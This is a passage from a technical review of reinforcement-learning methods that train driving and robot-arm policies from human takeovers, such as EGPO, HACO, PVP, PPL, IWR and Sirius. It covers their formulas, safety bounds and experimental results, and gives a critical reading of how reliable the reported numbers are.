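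Penalizing the agent for every step of a takeover works well when the guardian judges each proposed action separately. It works less well with a person, who may keep control for several seconds after the danger has passed, because the agent would be penalized for the delay. HACO therefore penalizes the agent only when a takeover begins. *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes another method for learning to drive that does this, with a penalty that grows as the agent's action differs more from the one that replaced it.

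### What the safety theorem guarantees

Peng and colleagues also prove a limit on the danger during EGPO's training. Let ε be an upper limit, in every state, on the probability that the expert's own action is unsafe. The expected discounted number of unsafe steps is then at most

ε / (1 − γ) · [ 1 + 1/η + γK′ / (1 − γ) ]

where K′ measures the set of actions that the guardian accepts, in the state where this set is largest. A higher η makes the guardian stricter, which lowers both 1/η and K′.

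With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and η = 0.05, the factor in front is 1 and the bound is 1 + 20 + 99K′ = 21 + 99K′. A car that did something unsafe at every step would score 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound is only informative if K′ is below about 0.8. If steering and pedal position each range from −1 to 1, the possible actions have a total area of 4, so the guardian would have to reject at least four fifths of them in every state, even on an empty, straight road. If it accepted half of them, K′ would be 2 and the bound would be 219, more than twice the trivial limit.

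The bound shrinks in proportion to ε, so it would be about 22 for the same K′ if the expert erred once in a thousand steps. However, part of the proof holds only if the agent's probability density never exceeds 1. A trained policy that almost always chooses the same steering angle has a much higher density at that angle, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover it.

The theorem covers the agent and the guardian driving together. If the agent provokes a takeover at every step, the expert does all the driving, and the risk is at most ε/(1 − γ), which is 1 in the example. By this measure, that agent's training is the safest, even though it has learned nothing.

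### Results in simulated traffic

Peng and colleagues tested EGPO in MetaDrive, a driving simulator that generates road networks with traffic, cones and broken-down vehicles. They trained the agent on 100 scenes and tested it without the guardian on 50 others. The agent earned reward for moving towards its destination and 20 points for arriving. Each run took about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving, and they repeated each experiment five times. In the table, cost mainly counts collisions.

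| Method | Test return | Test cost per episode | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert itself | 392 | 1.26 | 86% |
| EGPO | 388 | 0.56 | 85% |
| EGPO without the conservative term | 378 | 0.43 | 80% |
| EGPO without task reward | 380 | 0.43 | 79% |
| EGPO without PID | 339 | 0.59 | 67% |
| EGPO with a distance rule as the switch | 339 | 0.91 | 57% |
| EGPO without the takeover limit | 38 | 1.00 | 0% |
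| CQL on expert recordings | 374 | 0.24 | 72% |
| SAC with a penalty for collisions | 346 | 8.68 | 68% |
| DAgger | 346 | 0.67 | 66% |
| SAC with a limit on collisions | 334 | 2.21 | 65% |
| Behavioural cloning | 362 | 0.13 | 57% |

The takeover limit matters far more than any other part. The PID update also makes a clear difference, and training without it was very unstable. The conservative term and the task reward matter less, since removing them causes drops of five and six points, about as large as the variation between runs. An agent without any task reward still succeeds in 79% of episodes, which suggests that most of what it learns comes from the guardian.

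Behavioural cloning's low score for safety violations is misleading, because the cloned car averaged 15 km/h, against 27.5 km/h for EGPO, and often failed to reach its destination.

EGPO nearly matched its expert's success rate with fewer collisions, but it relied on an expert that Peng and colleagues had already trained for a long time on very large batches of data, with extra penalties for dangerous actions. EGPO's 200,000 steps don't include that training. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning therefore shows how quickly an agent can learn from a good driver, but it doesn't show how much training it takes to produce a good driver from scratch.

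In a small trial, a person replaced the expert and supervised the car on a single map. After 15,000 steps, the agent succeeded in 90% of tests, compared with 95% for the person, with a total training cost of about 6. SAC with a limit on collisions reached 94%, but needed 185,000 steps and had a training cost of about 450. Behavioural cloning on 15,000 steps of the person's own driving never succeeded. The trial shows that the method can work with human takeovers, but one person and one map are too few to show much about how reliably it works.

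### When the guardian is a poor driver

A takeover limit pushes the agent towards whatever the guardian accepts, which is a problem when the guardian drives badly. Peng and colleagues repeated the training with two unfinished experts that succeeded in only 60% and 30% of tests. The agents had more accidents during training and earned less reward afterwards. Peng and colleagues suspect that an unfinished expert takes over somewhat chaotically, which makes its signals hard to learn from.

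*Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes how EGPO's switch can stop an agent from learning to overtake. When the car is behind a slow vehicle, a cautious expert would rarely overtake, so the switch blocks the agent each time it tries. The agent never completes an overtake and so can't discover that overtaking is better.

Their method, TS2C, hands control to the expert only if the expert's value estimates predict that the agent's action would reduce future reward by more than a set amount, or if those estimates are too uncertain. The agent can therefore overtake another car when that looks beneficial. TS2C also subtracts reward on the step before each takeover, much as RLIF does. In MetaDrive, TS2C's agents learned to drive well with good, medium and poor experts, while EGPO's agents stayed close to the level of the weaker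 experts. The share of steps with takeovers fell quickly under TS2C but remained high under EGPO. However, unlike EGPO, TS2C needs a task reward to estimate values.

Xue and colleagues give a second reason to keep takeovers rare. They prove that the states in the training data can differ from those the agent will meet alone by an amount proportional to the takeover rate, weighted by how much the agent and the guardian disagree. An agent that hands over at every difficult junction gets plenty of data about junctions, but all of it starts from states that the guardian's driving led to.

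### Removing the credit for the rescue

A penalty for takeovers is meant to outweigh the reward the agent gets from being rescued. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) removes that reward altogether. Its algorithm, SAILR, lets a backup policy bring the robot to safety, but the agent's training data end at the takeover with a reward of −1. In the earlier example, drifting is worth −1 whatever happens next, because the agent gets no credit for the other driver's arrival. Staying in lane is therefore better even for an agent that arrives on only 20% of its trips, and designers don't have to tune a penalty.

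Wagener and colleagues prove that the best policies under this scheme never trigger a takeover, provided that in every situation where some actions would trigger one, at least one other action would not. Their automatic rule meets this condition because it takes over only when the agent's action is riskier than the backup's by more than a set margin. A person who always takes the wheel at a particular roundabout, whatever the agent does, would violate the condition. The agent might then drive to the roundabout, because the reward it collects on the way can outweigh the −1 penalty.

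SAILR's guarantee also covers the agent after training, when nobody can take over. If training comes close to the best policy under the modified rewards, the agent alone is almost as safe as the backup policy. However, the agent never learns what happens after a takeover, which is a disadvantage. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the maximum return is 100. If the ideal policy has a 1% chance of triggering a takeover, the guarantee allows a loss of 2 points, but at 20% it allows a loss of 40.

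Recent work on robot arms addresses a milder form of the same error. An arm reaches in the wrong direction, a person rescues the attempt, and the success then raises the value of the bad reach. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) solves this by crediting the final outcome only to the agent's steps after the last takeover. (VLAs are robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions.) If the attempt fails later, the failure doesn't count against the person's corrections. But good steps before the takeover also get no credit for a success.

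*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) lowers the training targets only for the bad stretch before a takeover. Its method, PACT, trains a model on 20 demonstrations to estimate how much of the task is complete, and a drop in this estimate marks the start of the bad stretch. PACT then compares the Q-values of the agent's action and the human's action at the takeover onset. If the agent's action has a Q-value of 0.8 and the human's has 0.6, the agent's action is overrated by at least 0.2. PACT subtracts 0.2 from the training target for the last step of the bad stretch and smaller amounts from the targets for earlier steps.

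On five tasks with a real robot arm, average success rose from 58% with HIL-SERL to 82.5% with PACT, and the share of steps under human control fell from 47% to 32%. Much of the gain came from the hardest task, assembly, where success rose from 10% to 62.5%. PACT also trains the policy directly towards the person's corrections, so the comparison with HIL-SERL doesn't isolate the effect of better credit assignment.

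The adjustment is zero whenever the human action already has a higher Q-value than the agent's, even if the rescue has inflated the values of the whole stretch. *ReF-HIL* (2026) similarly objects that human actions can remain undervalued even when they rank above the agent's. It proposes learning a separate reference value from successful human experience.

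## How can an agent learn from takeovers without any reward function?

Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), developed by Li and colleagues, trains a car without rewarding it for arriving or penalizing it for crashing. The car learns only from its human supervisor. RLIF also works without a task reward, but its reward depends only on when takeovers happen, so a car can satisfy it by standing still. HACO also learns from the supervisor's actions, which show the car what it should do.

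### Ranking the human action above the agent action

HACO trains a proxy value Q(s, a), which is a Q-value with no reward behind it. At every step of a takeover, the software stores both the action the agent proposed and the action the person took. Training then minimises

I · [ Q(s, a_agent) − Q(s, a_human) ]

where I is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The expression falls when the value of the human action rises or that of the agent action drops. EGPO uses a similar term, also taken from conservative Q-learning. It tells the agent that the human action was better in this state, but not by how much.

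This ranking covers only the states where a takeover happened. For all steps, including those the agent drove alone, HACO adds a TD update with the reward left out. It moves Q(s, a) for the executed action towards

γ [ Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′) ]

where a′ is the action the agent would choose in the next state. An action is therefore valuable if it leads to a state in which the agent has valuable actions.

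The term −α log π is an entropy bonus, the same bonus for randomness that SAC uses. Li and colleagues include it because high values can spread backwards only from states the agent visits.

To keep the agent from provoking takeovers, HACO trains a second value function, Q_int, which predicts their future cost. The policy maximises

Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) − Q_int(s, a)

### Charging for disagreement

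The agent pays for a takeover only at its onset, and the price depends on how much the two actions differ:

C = 1 − (a_agent · a_human) / (‖a_agent‖ ‖a_human‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions, drawn as arrows with steering on one axis and the pedals on the other. The cost is 0 if the arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.

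Suppose the agent accelerates straight ahead, (0, 0.8). If the person brakes, (0, −0.8), the cost is 2. If the person also accelerates but steers slightly to one side, (0.2, 0.8), the cosine is 0.97 and the cost is 0.03. The formula ignores how strong an action is, so if the agent touches the brake and the person makes an emergency stop, the cost is 0, the same as for full agreement.

A simpler design would assign a cost of 1 to every takeover. When Li and colleagues tried this, the trained car never left its starting point in the tests. They attribute the failure to the timing of takeovers. Suppose the car drifts towards a traffic cone and begins to brake just as the person, reacting a moment late, takes over. The car is right to brake, but a constant cost still gives its action the full penalty of 1. The cosine cost is near zero because the person is braking too.

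With a constant cost, correct and incorrect driving can both have a high cost, so the agent can't tell which way of driving is safe. This result comes from a single run, but it resembles that of the lunar lander that avoided takeovers by staying away from the ground.

*HAIM-DRL* (2024) reuses the ranking and the cosine cost at the onset of a takeover. It adds a cost for sudden acceleration that disturbs the traffic behind the car.

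### What HACO achieved

In the main experiment, a person with a steering wheel supervised a car in 50 MetaDrive scenes. The car was then tested without supervision in 50 other scenes. Training lasted 30,000 steps, or about 50 minutes, and the person drove for 8,316 of those steps. The table compares the results with those of other methods, including PPO, another standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

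| Method | Training steps | Crashes during training | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 83% |
| SAC with a crash penalty | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 82% |
| SAC with a crash limit | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 73% |
| PPO with a crash penalty | 1,000,000 | 24,340 | 69% |
| Weighted imitation | 50,000 | 77 | 64% |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 4% |
| Behavioural cloning | 36,000 (recorded) | none | 1% |

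HACO had about 90 times fewer crashes than SAC with a crash penalty, but its training was 33 times shorter. HACO crashed once per thousand steps and SAC 2.8 times. Most of the reduction therefore comes from learning faster, and a smaller part from the supervisor preventing crashes.

The trained car also crashed more often than the person who taught it, with 0.79 crashes per test episode compared with 0.16. SAC with a crash penalty had 0.73.

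In CARLA, another driving simulator, HACO trained for 8,000 steps and PPO for 500,000. Both succeeded in 35% of tests in a town they had not trained in, but HACO had about a seventh of PPO's safety violations.

The supervisor's habits made a large difference. When the person took over rarely but for long stretches, success in MetaDrive was only 40%. HACO's cars also learned from the supervisor to drive slowly and often give way at junctions, because people usually rescue a car by slowing it down.

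### Fixed labels in place of a ranking

Peng and colleagues name three problems with HACO: its cars jitter, forget what they have learned, and struggle to learn manoeuvres that are rare but crucial. Their method, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), has no takeover cost. It replaces the ranking with two fixed labels, +1 for the human action and −1 for the rejected agent action. On the steps of a takeover, it minimises

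[ Q(s, a_human) − 1 ]² + [ Q(s, a_agent) + 1 ]²

and on all steps, whoever was driving, it also minimises

[ Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′) ]²

Multiplying out the first expression shows how it relates to HACO:

Q(s, a_human)² + Q(s, a_agent)² + 2 + 2 [ Q(s, a_agent) − Q(s, a_human) ]

The last part is HACO's ranking term multiplied by two. Pushing the two values further apart always reduces that term, so the squares, which are new, are needed to stop the values from growing without limit.

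Unlimited values are a particular problem when the human actions are extreme. A person with a gamepad tends to push the stick as far as it goes, so the value of full steering lock keeps rising and the policy learns to steer to full lock. When Peng and colleagues put the plain ranking back into PVP in CARLA, success fell from 73% to 27%.

PVP also stores human and agent steps in separate buffers and draws equally from both for each training batch. Peng and colleagues had noticed that cars sometimes failed to learn how to set off, even after several demonstrations, because setting off takes only a few steps and these were far outnumbered by other data. In one of their experiments, the person drove for 1,200 of 20,000 steps, so a random batch of 100 would contain about 6 human steps instead of the 50 in a balanced batch.

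Finally, PVP's agent is deterministic, so it always proposes its current best action. HACO's agent chooses partly at random, and supervisors found it tiring to watch and correct the erratic steering of such agents. When Peng and colleagues made PVP's agent partly random too, its success rate in CARLA dropped to 20%, and the person had to drive for 12,300 steps instead of 6,600.

### How a label reaches a state where nobody intervened

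Suppose a car approaches a lorry parked in its lane and passes through three states: A at 60 metres, B at 40 metres and C at 20 metres. The car stays in its lane at A and B, and the person lets it. At C it proposes to stay in its lane again, and the person takes over and changes lanes. The takeover labels two actions at C. With a discount factor of 0.9, TD updates then carry the higher label back:

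| State | Action | Source of the value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Change lanes | Label for the human action | 1 |
| C | Stay in lane | Label for the rejected action | −1 |
| B | Stay in lane | 0.9 × best value at C | 0.9 |
| A | Stay in lane | 0.9 × best value at B | 0.81 |

With PVP, the car learns that it may approach the lorry, because at C there is a good way past it, and it learns to make the person's late lane change itself. RLIF would use the same drive to teach the car to change lanes earlier, because it would put a reward of −1 on the step from B to C.

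Steering angles are continuous, so the software can't check all of them to find the one with the highest value. PVP's driving agents use TD3, a standard algorithm that uses the policy's own choice in place of the best action. As long as the agent would still stay in its lane at C, B gets a value of 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, and A gets −0.81. The values become positive once the agent has learned to change lanes at C. A stretch of road therefore has a low value until the agent can handle what comes next.

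Peng and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, so a label still has 37% of its value 100 steps earlier. Without the TD updates, the success rate in MetaDrive was 22%, compared with 86% for the full method. The labels alone don't cover the long stretches when the person watched without taking over.

### Why the labels cannot be rewards

If the human action gets a reward of +1 and the rejected action gets −1, an ordinary algorithm can't use the −1. A TD update needs the state that follows an action, and the car never carried out the rejected one.

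Human actions could be given a reward of +1, but rewards add up over time, which is why the agent in Peng and colleagues' preliminary experiment kept provoking takeovers. Labels instead fix the value of a human action at 1, however long the takeover lasts, and the value of the agent's own proposed action at −1.

Adding an ordinary task reward to the labels didn't help either. Success fell from 86% to 76% in MetaDrive and from 73% to 47% in CARLA. Peng and colleagues suggest that the reward may not match what people want. The scales also differ greatly. A successful trip in MetaDrive earns roughly 350 points, while the labels hold values at 1 and −1. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, similarly warn that mixing rewards with proxy values can make training unstable.

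### PVP in three driving simulators

In MetaDrive, a person with a keyboard supervised the car for 40,000 steps and drove for 14,600 of them. The car crashed 77 times during training and then succeeded in 86% of tests. TD3 with an ordinary reward succeeded in 70% after a million training steps and 1,740 crashes.

In CARLA, PVP succeeded on 73% of routes after 24,000 steps, while TD3 and PPO completed none after a million. The tests used the same town as the training, so they show less about how well the car drives on new roads.

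The third simulator was the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Training took 16 minutes and 20,000 steps, and the person drove for 1,200 of them. TD3 needed 300,000 steps to do about as well. The test used one new scene.

Peng and colleagues tested several saved versions of each agent and reported the best one, which somewhat inflates every method's scores. Most PVP variants were also trained only once. A gap as large as the one between 22% and 86% is still convincing, but a smaller one, such as the gap in CARLA between 33% without balanced batches and 47% with a task reward, could easily be due to chance.

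They also asked five students to train agents with four methods, in random order, and to rate each from 1 to 5. A higher stress score means the supervisor was more relaxed.

| Method | Follows the person's intentions | Performance | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Weighted imitation | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| HACO | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| HG-DAgger | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Five people are too few to show whether PVP and weighted imitation differ on stress. HACO's low score is clearer, and it fits the complaints about jittery steering.

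### Why HACO scored 83% and then 14%

HACO succeeded in 83% of tests in its own paper but in only 14% when Peng and colleagues reran it to compare it with PVP. Li, Peng and Zhou worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method can't explain the difference.

The control device explains part of the gap. The original experiment used a steering wheel, while the 14% result came from runs with a keyboard. In the new runs, HACO reached 36% with a wheel and 0% with a gamepad, while PVP stayed between 81% and 92% with all three devices. Even with a wheel, HACO was 47 points below its original result.

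The supervisor also drove more in the new run with a wheel, for 53% of the steps compared with 28% in the original experiment. Li and colleagues had already found that a change in the supervisor's habits could halve HACO's success rate.

The new runs also used batches of 128 steps instead of 1,024, a learning rate three times as high, and a weight of 1 instead of 10 on the ranking term. HACO learns which actions people prefer from that term, so a much lower weight could plausibly make it perform much worse.

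Finally, the original score is an average of three runs, while each new score comes from one. Because so many things changed at once, the results don't show which mattered most.

Other groups' experiments help put the two numbers in context. Li, Wang and colleagues, mostly at Tianjin University, trained PVP three times with a steering wheel. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) tested several methods with a gamepad and a much smaller budget of 10,000 steps. The table shows test success in MetaDrive with human supervisors.

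| Method | Li and colleagues, wheel, 30,000–50,000 steps | Peng and colleagues, keyboard, 40,000–51,000 steps | Li, Wang and colleagues, wheel, 50,000 steps | Cai and colleagues, gamepad, 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 83% | 14% | not tested | 11% |
| PVP | not tested | 86% | 81% | 46% |
| Weighted imitation | 64% | 47% | 70% | 23% |
| HG-DAgger | 4% | 5% | 30% | not tested |

Success rates for weighted imitation also vary widely, from 23% to 70%, so a method's success rate in one paper is weak evidence of how it would rank in another. The evidence for PVP is stronger than for HACO because a largely separate group obtained nearly the same result. HACO can reach 83% under favourable conditions, but that figure does not reliably predict what a new user would get.

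### Two robots trained in fifteen minutes

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, applied PVP to real robots. Their version, PVP4Real, keeps the two labels and the TD updates and adds a behavioural cloning term, which trains the policy directly to choose the human action in the states where the person took over. In PVP, the human action affects the policy only through the Q-values, which take time to become accurate. The extra term also keeps the policy close to actions that somebody has tried.

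They trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot from scratch. In one task, the delivery robot had to drive along a corridor 20 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, using only colour and depth images, while avoiding obstacles and people. In the other, both robots had to follow a person across a car park from about 4 metres away. An existing detector located the person in the camera image.

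Each training run had 2,000 steps at five steps a second, which is about 7 minutes of supervision. Including computing overhead, each run took less than 15 minutes. The baseline was a policy cloned from about 2,000 steps of demonstrations. The researchers tested each skill 20 times.

| Task and robot | Skill | Behavioural cloning | PVP4Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, delivery robot | Drive straight | 25% | 100% |
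| Corridor, delivery robot | Avoid static obstacles | 50% | 85% |
| Corridor, delivery robot | Avoid a moving person | 45% | 90% |
| Corridor, delivery robot | Emergency stop | 60% | 100% |
| Following, delivery robot | Sudden stop | 45% | 85% |
| Following, four-legged robot | Sudden stop | 80% | 100% |
| Following, four-legged robot | Sharp turn | 0% | 100% |

The sharp turn is the most striking result, because nobody had demonstrated it during training. The person walked off at a right angle and could quickly leave the camera's view. The cloned policy had hardly any examples of losing sight of the person, so it hadn't learned to recover. Under PVP4Real, the robot had itself lost sight of the person during training, and the supervisor had corrected it.

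These tests show that proxy values can work with real cameras and motors. They don't show how much the labels contribute, since behavioural cloning was the only other method tried on the robots. HG-DAgger would have been a more informative comparison because it also lets robots make mistakes and receive corrections. In simulation, with a trained policy as the supervisor, PVP4Real needed less supervision than PVP over eight repeated runs. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) applies proxy values to a real car.

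### Extending a takeover to predicted states

A careful supervisor steps in early, while the car is still safe. This prevents accidents, but it leaves the training data with few examples of what to do closer to danger. An agent that later gets that close on its own has no label to guide it.

Cai and colleagues address this with Predictive Preference Learning (PPL). Once a second, the software predicts where the car would go if it repeated its current action for ten steps, and shows this path on the screen. If the path leads to a crash, the person takes over. PPL then assumes the person would also prefer their action to the agent's in the next few predicted states. Each moment of human control therefore produces several comparisons, including some in states the car never reached.

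PPL uses no Q-values. For each real or predicted state s, it trains the policy π to make the human action more likely than the agent action by minimising

−log σ( β [ log π(a_human|s) − log π(a_agent|s) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is 0.1. If the policy gives the human action a probability of 0.1 and the agent action 0.4, the loss is 0.76. If the probabilities are the other way round, it is 0.63. PPL adds a behavioural cloning term for the states in which the person actually drove.

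The number of predicted states, L, involves a trade-off. With a small L, the comparisons don't reach the dangerous states. With a large L, they may be wrong, because a gentle turn that avoids an obstacle from far away is no use just in front of it. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between the person's performance and the agent's, which has the form

O( √(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist )

Here ε is the remaining training error, and δ_pref measures how much the assumed comparisons differ from those the person would make. δ_dist measures how much the states in the comparisons differ from the states the agent visits on its own. A larger L raises δ_pref and lowers δ_dist. In MetaDrive, L = 4 worked best, a horizon of less than half a second.

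After 10,000 steps and 12 minutes with human supervisors, PPL succeeded in 76% of tests, compared with 46% for PVP. The person drove for 2,900 steps under PPL and 4,900 under PVP. PPL also did better than PVP on two simulated robot-arm tasks, where a trained policy replaced the human supervisor.

A set of variants, also with a trained policy as the supervisor, shows where the improvement comes from:

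| Variant of PPL | Test success in MetaDrive |
|---|---|
| Full method | 81% |
| Simple physics model for the predictions | 78% |
| Behavioural cloning term only | 42% |
| Copying the human action in the predicted states | 36% |
| Comparisons only | 4% |

Copying the human action in the predicted states did no better than ignoring those states, but comparing it with the agent's own action there nearly doubled the success rate. This makes sense if the human action is rarely exactly right a few steps later but is still better than what the agent was about to do. The result with the physics model is also encouraging for real cars, since the model needs no simulator and just assumes that all other traffic stands still.

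### The assumption that human actions are good

All of these methods treat the human's action as correct. HACO ranks it above the agent's, PVP gives it a value of +1, and PPL labels it as preferred even in states the person never saw. Peng, Liu and Zhou explicitly assume that human actions are optimal, and Cai and colleagues list the same assumption as a limitation.

PVP's theory covers some human error during training. Let ε be the probability that a human action is undesirable, κ the probability that the person lets an undesirable agent action pass, and ψ the takeover rate, here the share of steps under human control. The expected discounted number of undesirable actions during training is at most

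(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

With κ = 0.01, ε = 0.05, ψ = 0.37 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 2.85 out of a possible 100. Human errors count only while the person is driving, so occasional mistakes do little harm at that stage. However, the bound does not cover the trained agent, and PVP trains that agent on each of those mistakes with a label of +1.

The label for the rejected action can also be wrong. PVP gives −1 to whatever the agent proposes throughout a takeover, even if the agent has already recovered. If the agent and the person brake identically, braking is labeled both −1 and +1, and the loss is smallest at a value of 0. HACO's ranking has no effect in this case because the two values cancel out. The agent's action at the onset of the takeover may not be the mistake either, since Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people often step in after a period of stalled progress.

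A competent but cautious driver who never lets the agent overtake can teach it the wrong lesson, because PVP then assigns −1 to overtaking and +1 to slowing down. Xue and colleagues raise this problem, as do Li, Wang and colleagues, whose method, C-HAC, therefore uses human labels only in a first stage of 50,000 steps. That stage brought the success rate in MetaDrive to 83%. A second policy then starts from the first and learns from an ordinary reward. It takes control only when its estimated return is high enough compared with that of the human-guided policy. After another 950,000 steps, the success rate was 91%, but this second stage needs the reward function that HACO and PVP were designed to avoid.

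## How should corrections be weighted and mixed with other data?

A supervised run usually produces far more agent steps than correction steps, and most projects also start with some full demonstrations. A cloned policy copies whatever dominates its training data, so the mixture affects what it learns. Methods that keep the agent's steps, which HG-DAgger discards, therefore need a way to weight each step.

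### Equal batches from unequal data

Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), a method by Mandlekar and colleagues, is based on the observation that for most of a robot arm's task, many different actions are good enough. An arm carrying a coffee pod can take almost any path to the machine, but at the slot a small error makes the pod hit the rim. Mandlekar and colleagues call places like the slot bottlenecks. Trained policies tend to fail at bottlenecks, so takeovers show where they are, and the corrections that follow are examples of how to get through them.

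Drawing equal numbers of steps from the corrections, D_I, and from all other data, D_R, has the same effect as giving each correction step a weight of

α = |D_R| / |D_I|

and every other step a weight of 1.

With 100 correction steps and 900 agent steps, α is 9. A batch of 100 contains 50 correction steps, compared with about 10 under uniform sampling. Each correction step therefore appears 5 times as often as under uniform sampling, and each agent step 0.56 times as often.

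Suppose the data contain ten steps from nearly the same position above the slot. In nine of them the agent pushes straight down, and in one the person moves the pod 1 mm to the left. A policy that minimises squared error learns the weighted average. Under uniform sampling it moves 0.1 mm to the left, and under IWR it moves 0.5 mm, which is better but still only half of the person's correction.

A correction's weight depends on how often people take over, not on how good the correction is. In *ALOE* (2026), the share of steps under human control fell from 81.2% to 6.0% over successive rounds of a phone assembly task. Sampling equal batches of human and agent steps from a single round would give an α of 0.23 at the start, so a correction would count for less than an agent step, and about 16 at the end. IWR pools the data from all rounds, which makes α vary less.

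### The derivation and where it stops

Mandlekar and colleagues justify IWR with expectation-maximisation (EM), a method that improves two unknowns in turn. Let τ be a complete attempt at the task, R(τ) its return, which must be positive, and p_θ(τ) the probability that the policy produces it. For any other distribution q over attempts,

log E_p[ R(τ) ] ≥ E_q[ log R(τ) + log p_θ(τ) − log q(τ) ]

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the log of the expected return. EM raises this bound in two alternating steps:

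1. Hold the policy fixed and choose the q that maximises E_q[ log R(τ) ] − KL(q ‖ p_θ). The KL divergence measures how far q departs from what the policy does on its own.
2. Hold q fixed and choose the policy that maximises E_q[ log π_θ(a|s) ]. This is behavioural cloning on data from q.

In IWR, the person carries out step 1, and retraining is step 2. The person's takeovers raise the return by turning failing attempts into successful ones. Otherwise the person leaves the robot alone, which keeps the data close to the policy's own behaviour. The KL term is a reason to keep the agent's steps in the dataset, because without them the data departs further from what the policy does.

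IWR fills half of each batch with corrections. Mandlekar and colleagues chose this ratio because it worked well across datasets without tuning, and it doesn't follow from the derivation. The exact solution to step 1 is q(τ) ∝ p_θ(τ)R(τ), which weights whole attempts by their return, whereas IWR weights single steps by who was in control. The derivation also assumes that a person's takeovers solve step 1, which nobody checks. If the person does something that the policy would never do, the KL divergence is infinite. IWR also lacks EM's usual guarantee that the bound never falls.

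### Threading a rod and making coffee

Mandlekar and colleagues tested IWR on two tasks with a simulated robot arm. In one, the arm threads a rod through a ring. In the other, it puts a pod into a coffee machine and closes the lid. The operators watched the arm in a web browser and steered it by moving a smartphone.

Each operator began with 30 demonstrations and then supervised three rounds. A round ended when the new corrections amounted to about a third of the initial data. For comparison, operators also recorded full demonstrations containing as much data as the corrections. The table shows success rates.

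| Method | Threading, one operator | Coffee machine, three operators |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| Additional full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| IWR with uniform sampling | 74.7% | not tested |
| IWR | 87.3% | 87.5% |

IWR reached 84% on threading after a single round, with a third of the additional human data. On the coffee machine task, scores for both IWR and HG-DAgger vary by about ±10 points, so the 18-point gap is convincing but its exact size is uncertain. All the scores come from the best saved version of each policy, which inflates the results for every method.

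Each method collected its own data, so IWR might have won because its better policies produced better data. To test this, Mandlekar and colleagues trained each method on the others' final threading data:

| Training method | HG-DAgger's data | Data from IWR with uniform sampling | IWR's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 72.0% | 81.3% |
| IWR with uniform sampling | 80.0% | 74.7% | 86.0% |
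| IWR | 87.3% | 84.7% | 87.3% |

IWR did best on all three datasets, so its advantage doesn't come only from better data. But on its own data, equal batches added only 1.3 points over uniform sampling, well within the variation between runs. Most of IWR's advantage over HG-DAgger on that data came from keeping the agent's steps.

### Ignoring the steps before a takeover

IWR clones the agent's mistakes along with its good steps. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a system called Sirius, which sorts the data into four classes: demonstrations, corrections, ordinary agent steps, and the 15 agent steps before each takeover. Fifteen steps take about two seconds, which was the operator's average reaction time.

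Each step in class c gets the weight P\*(c)/P(c), where P(c) is the class's actual share of the data and P\*(c) is its target share. Sirius sets P\* to one half for corrections and to zero for the steps before a takeover. Demonstrations keep their actual share, and ordinary agent steps make up the rest.

Suppose the 900 agent steps in the earlier example include the steps preceding four takeovers, and there are also 250 demonstration steps. The table shows the weights relative to uniform sampling.

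| Kind of step | Number | HG-DAgger | IWR | Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 100 | 3.57 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Demonstration | 250 | 3.57 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Ordinary agent step | 840 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Agent step just before a takeover | 60 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 |

If all nine of the agent's downward pushes at the slot came just before takeovers, Sirius would ignore them and learn the full 1 mm correction. The formula fails when demonstrations make up more than half of the data, because it then gives agent steps a negative share.

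Sirius did better than IWR on two simulated and two real tasks. Its success rate was 8% higher than earlier methods in simulation and 27% higher on real robots, where each result comes from one training run and 32 trials. In simulation, performance peaked when corrections made up half of the training data, and removing the special treatment of any class lowered it. However, only one operator supervised each task. A slower operator would leave some mistakes outside the 15-step window, and a faster one would make Sirius discard good steps.

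Similar weights are still in use. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning robot system for folding clothes, gives the highest weight to corrections and a lower weight to agent steps far from any takeover. The weight on agent steps falls gradually to zero over the five seconds before each takeover.

### Weighting steps by the progress they make

A fixed window is a crude way to find mistakes, because some steps before a takeover are fine and some corrections are clumsy. In *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) weight each short sequence of actions by how much closer it brings the robot to success. Their method, GR-BC, links similar-looking moments across all recordings and finds the shortest recorded route from each moment to a success. A sequence that shortens the remaining route gets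 a weight between 0.5 and 1.5. A sequence that doesn't shorten it, or that lengthens it too much partway through, gets 0, whether the human or the robot was in control.

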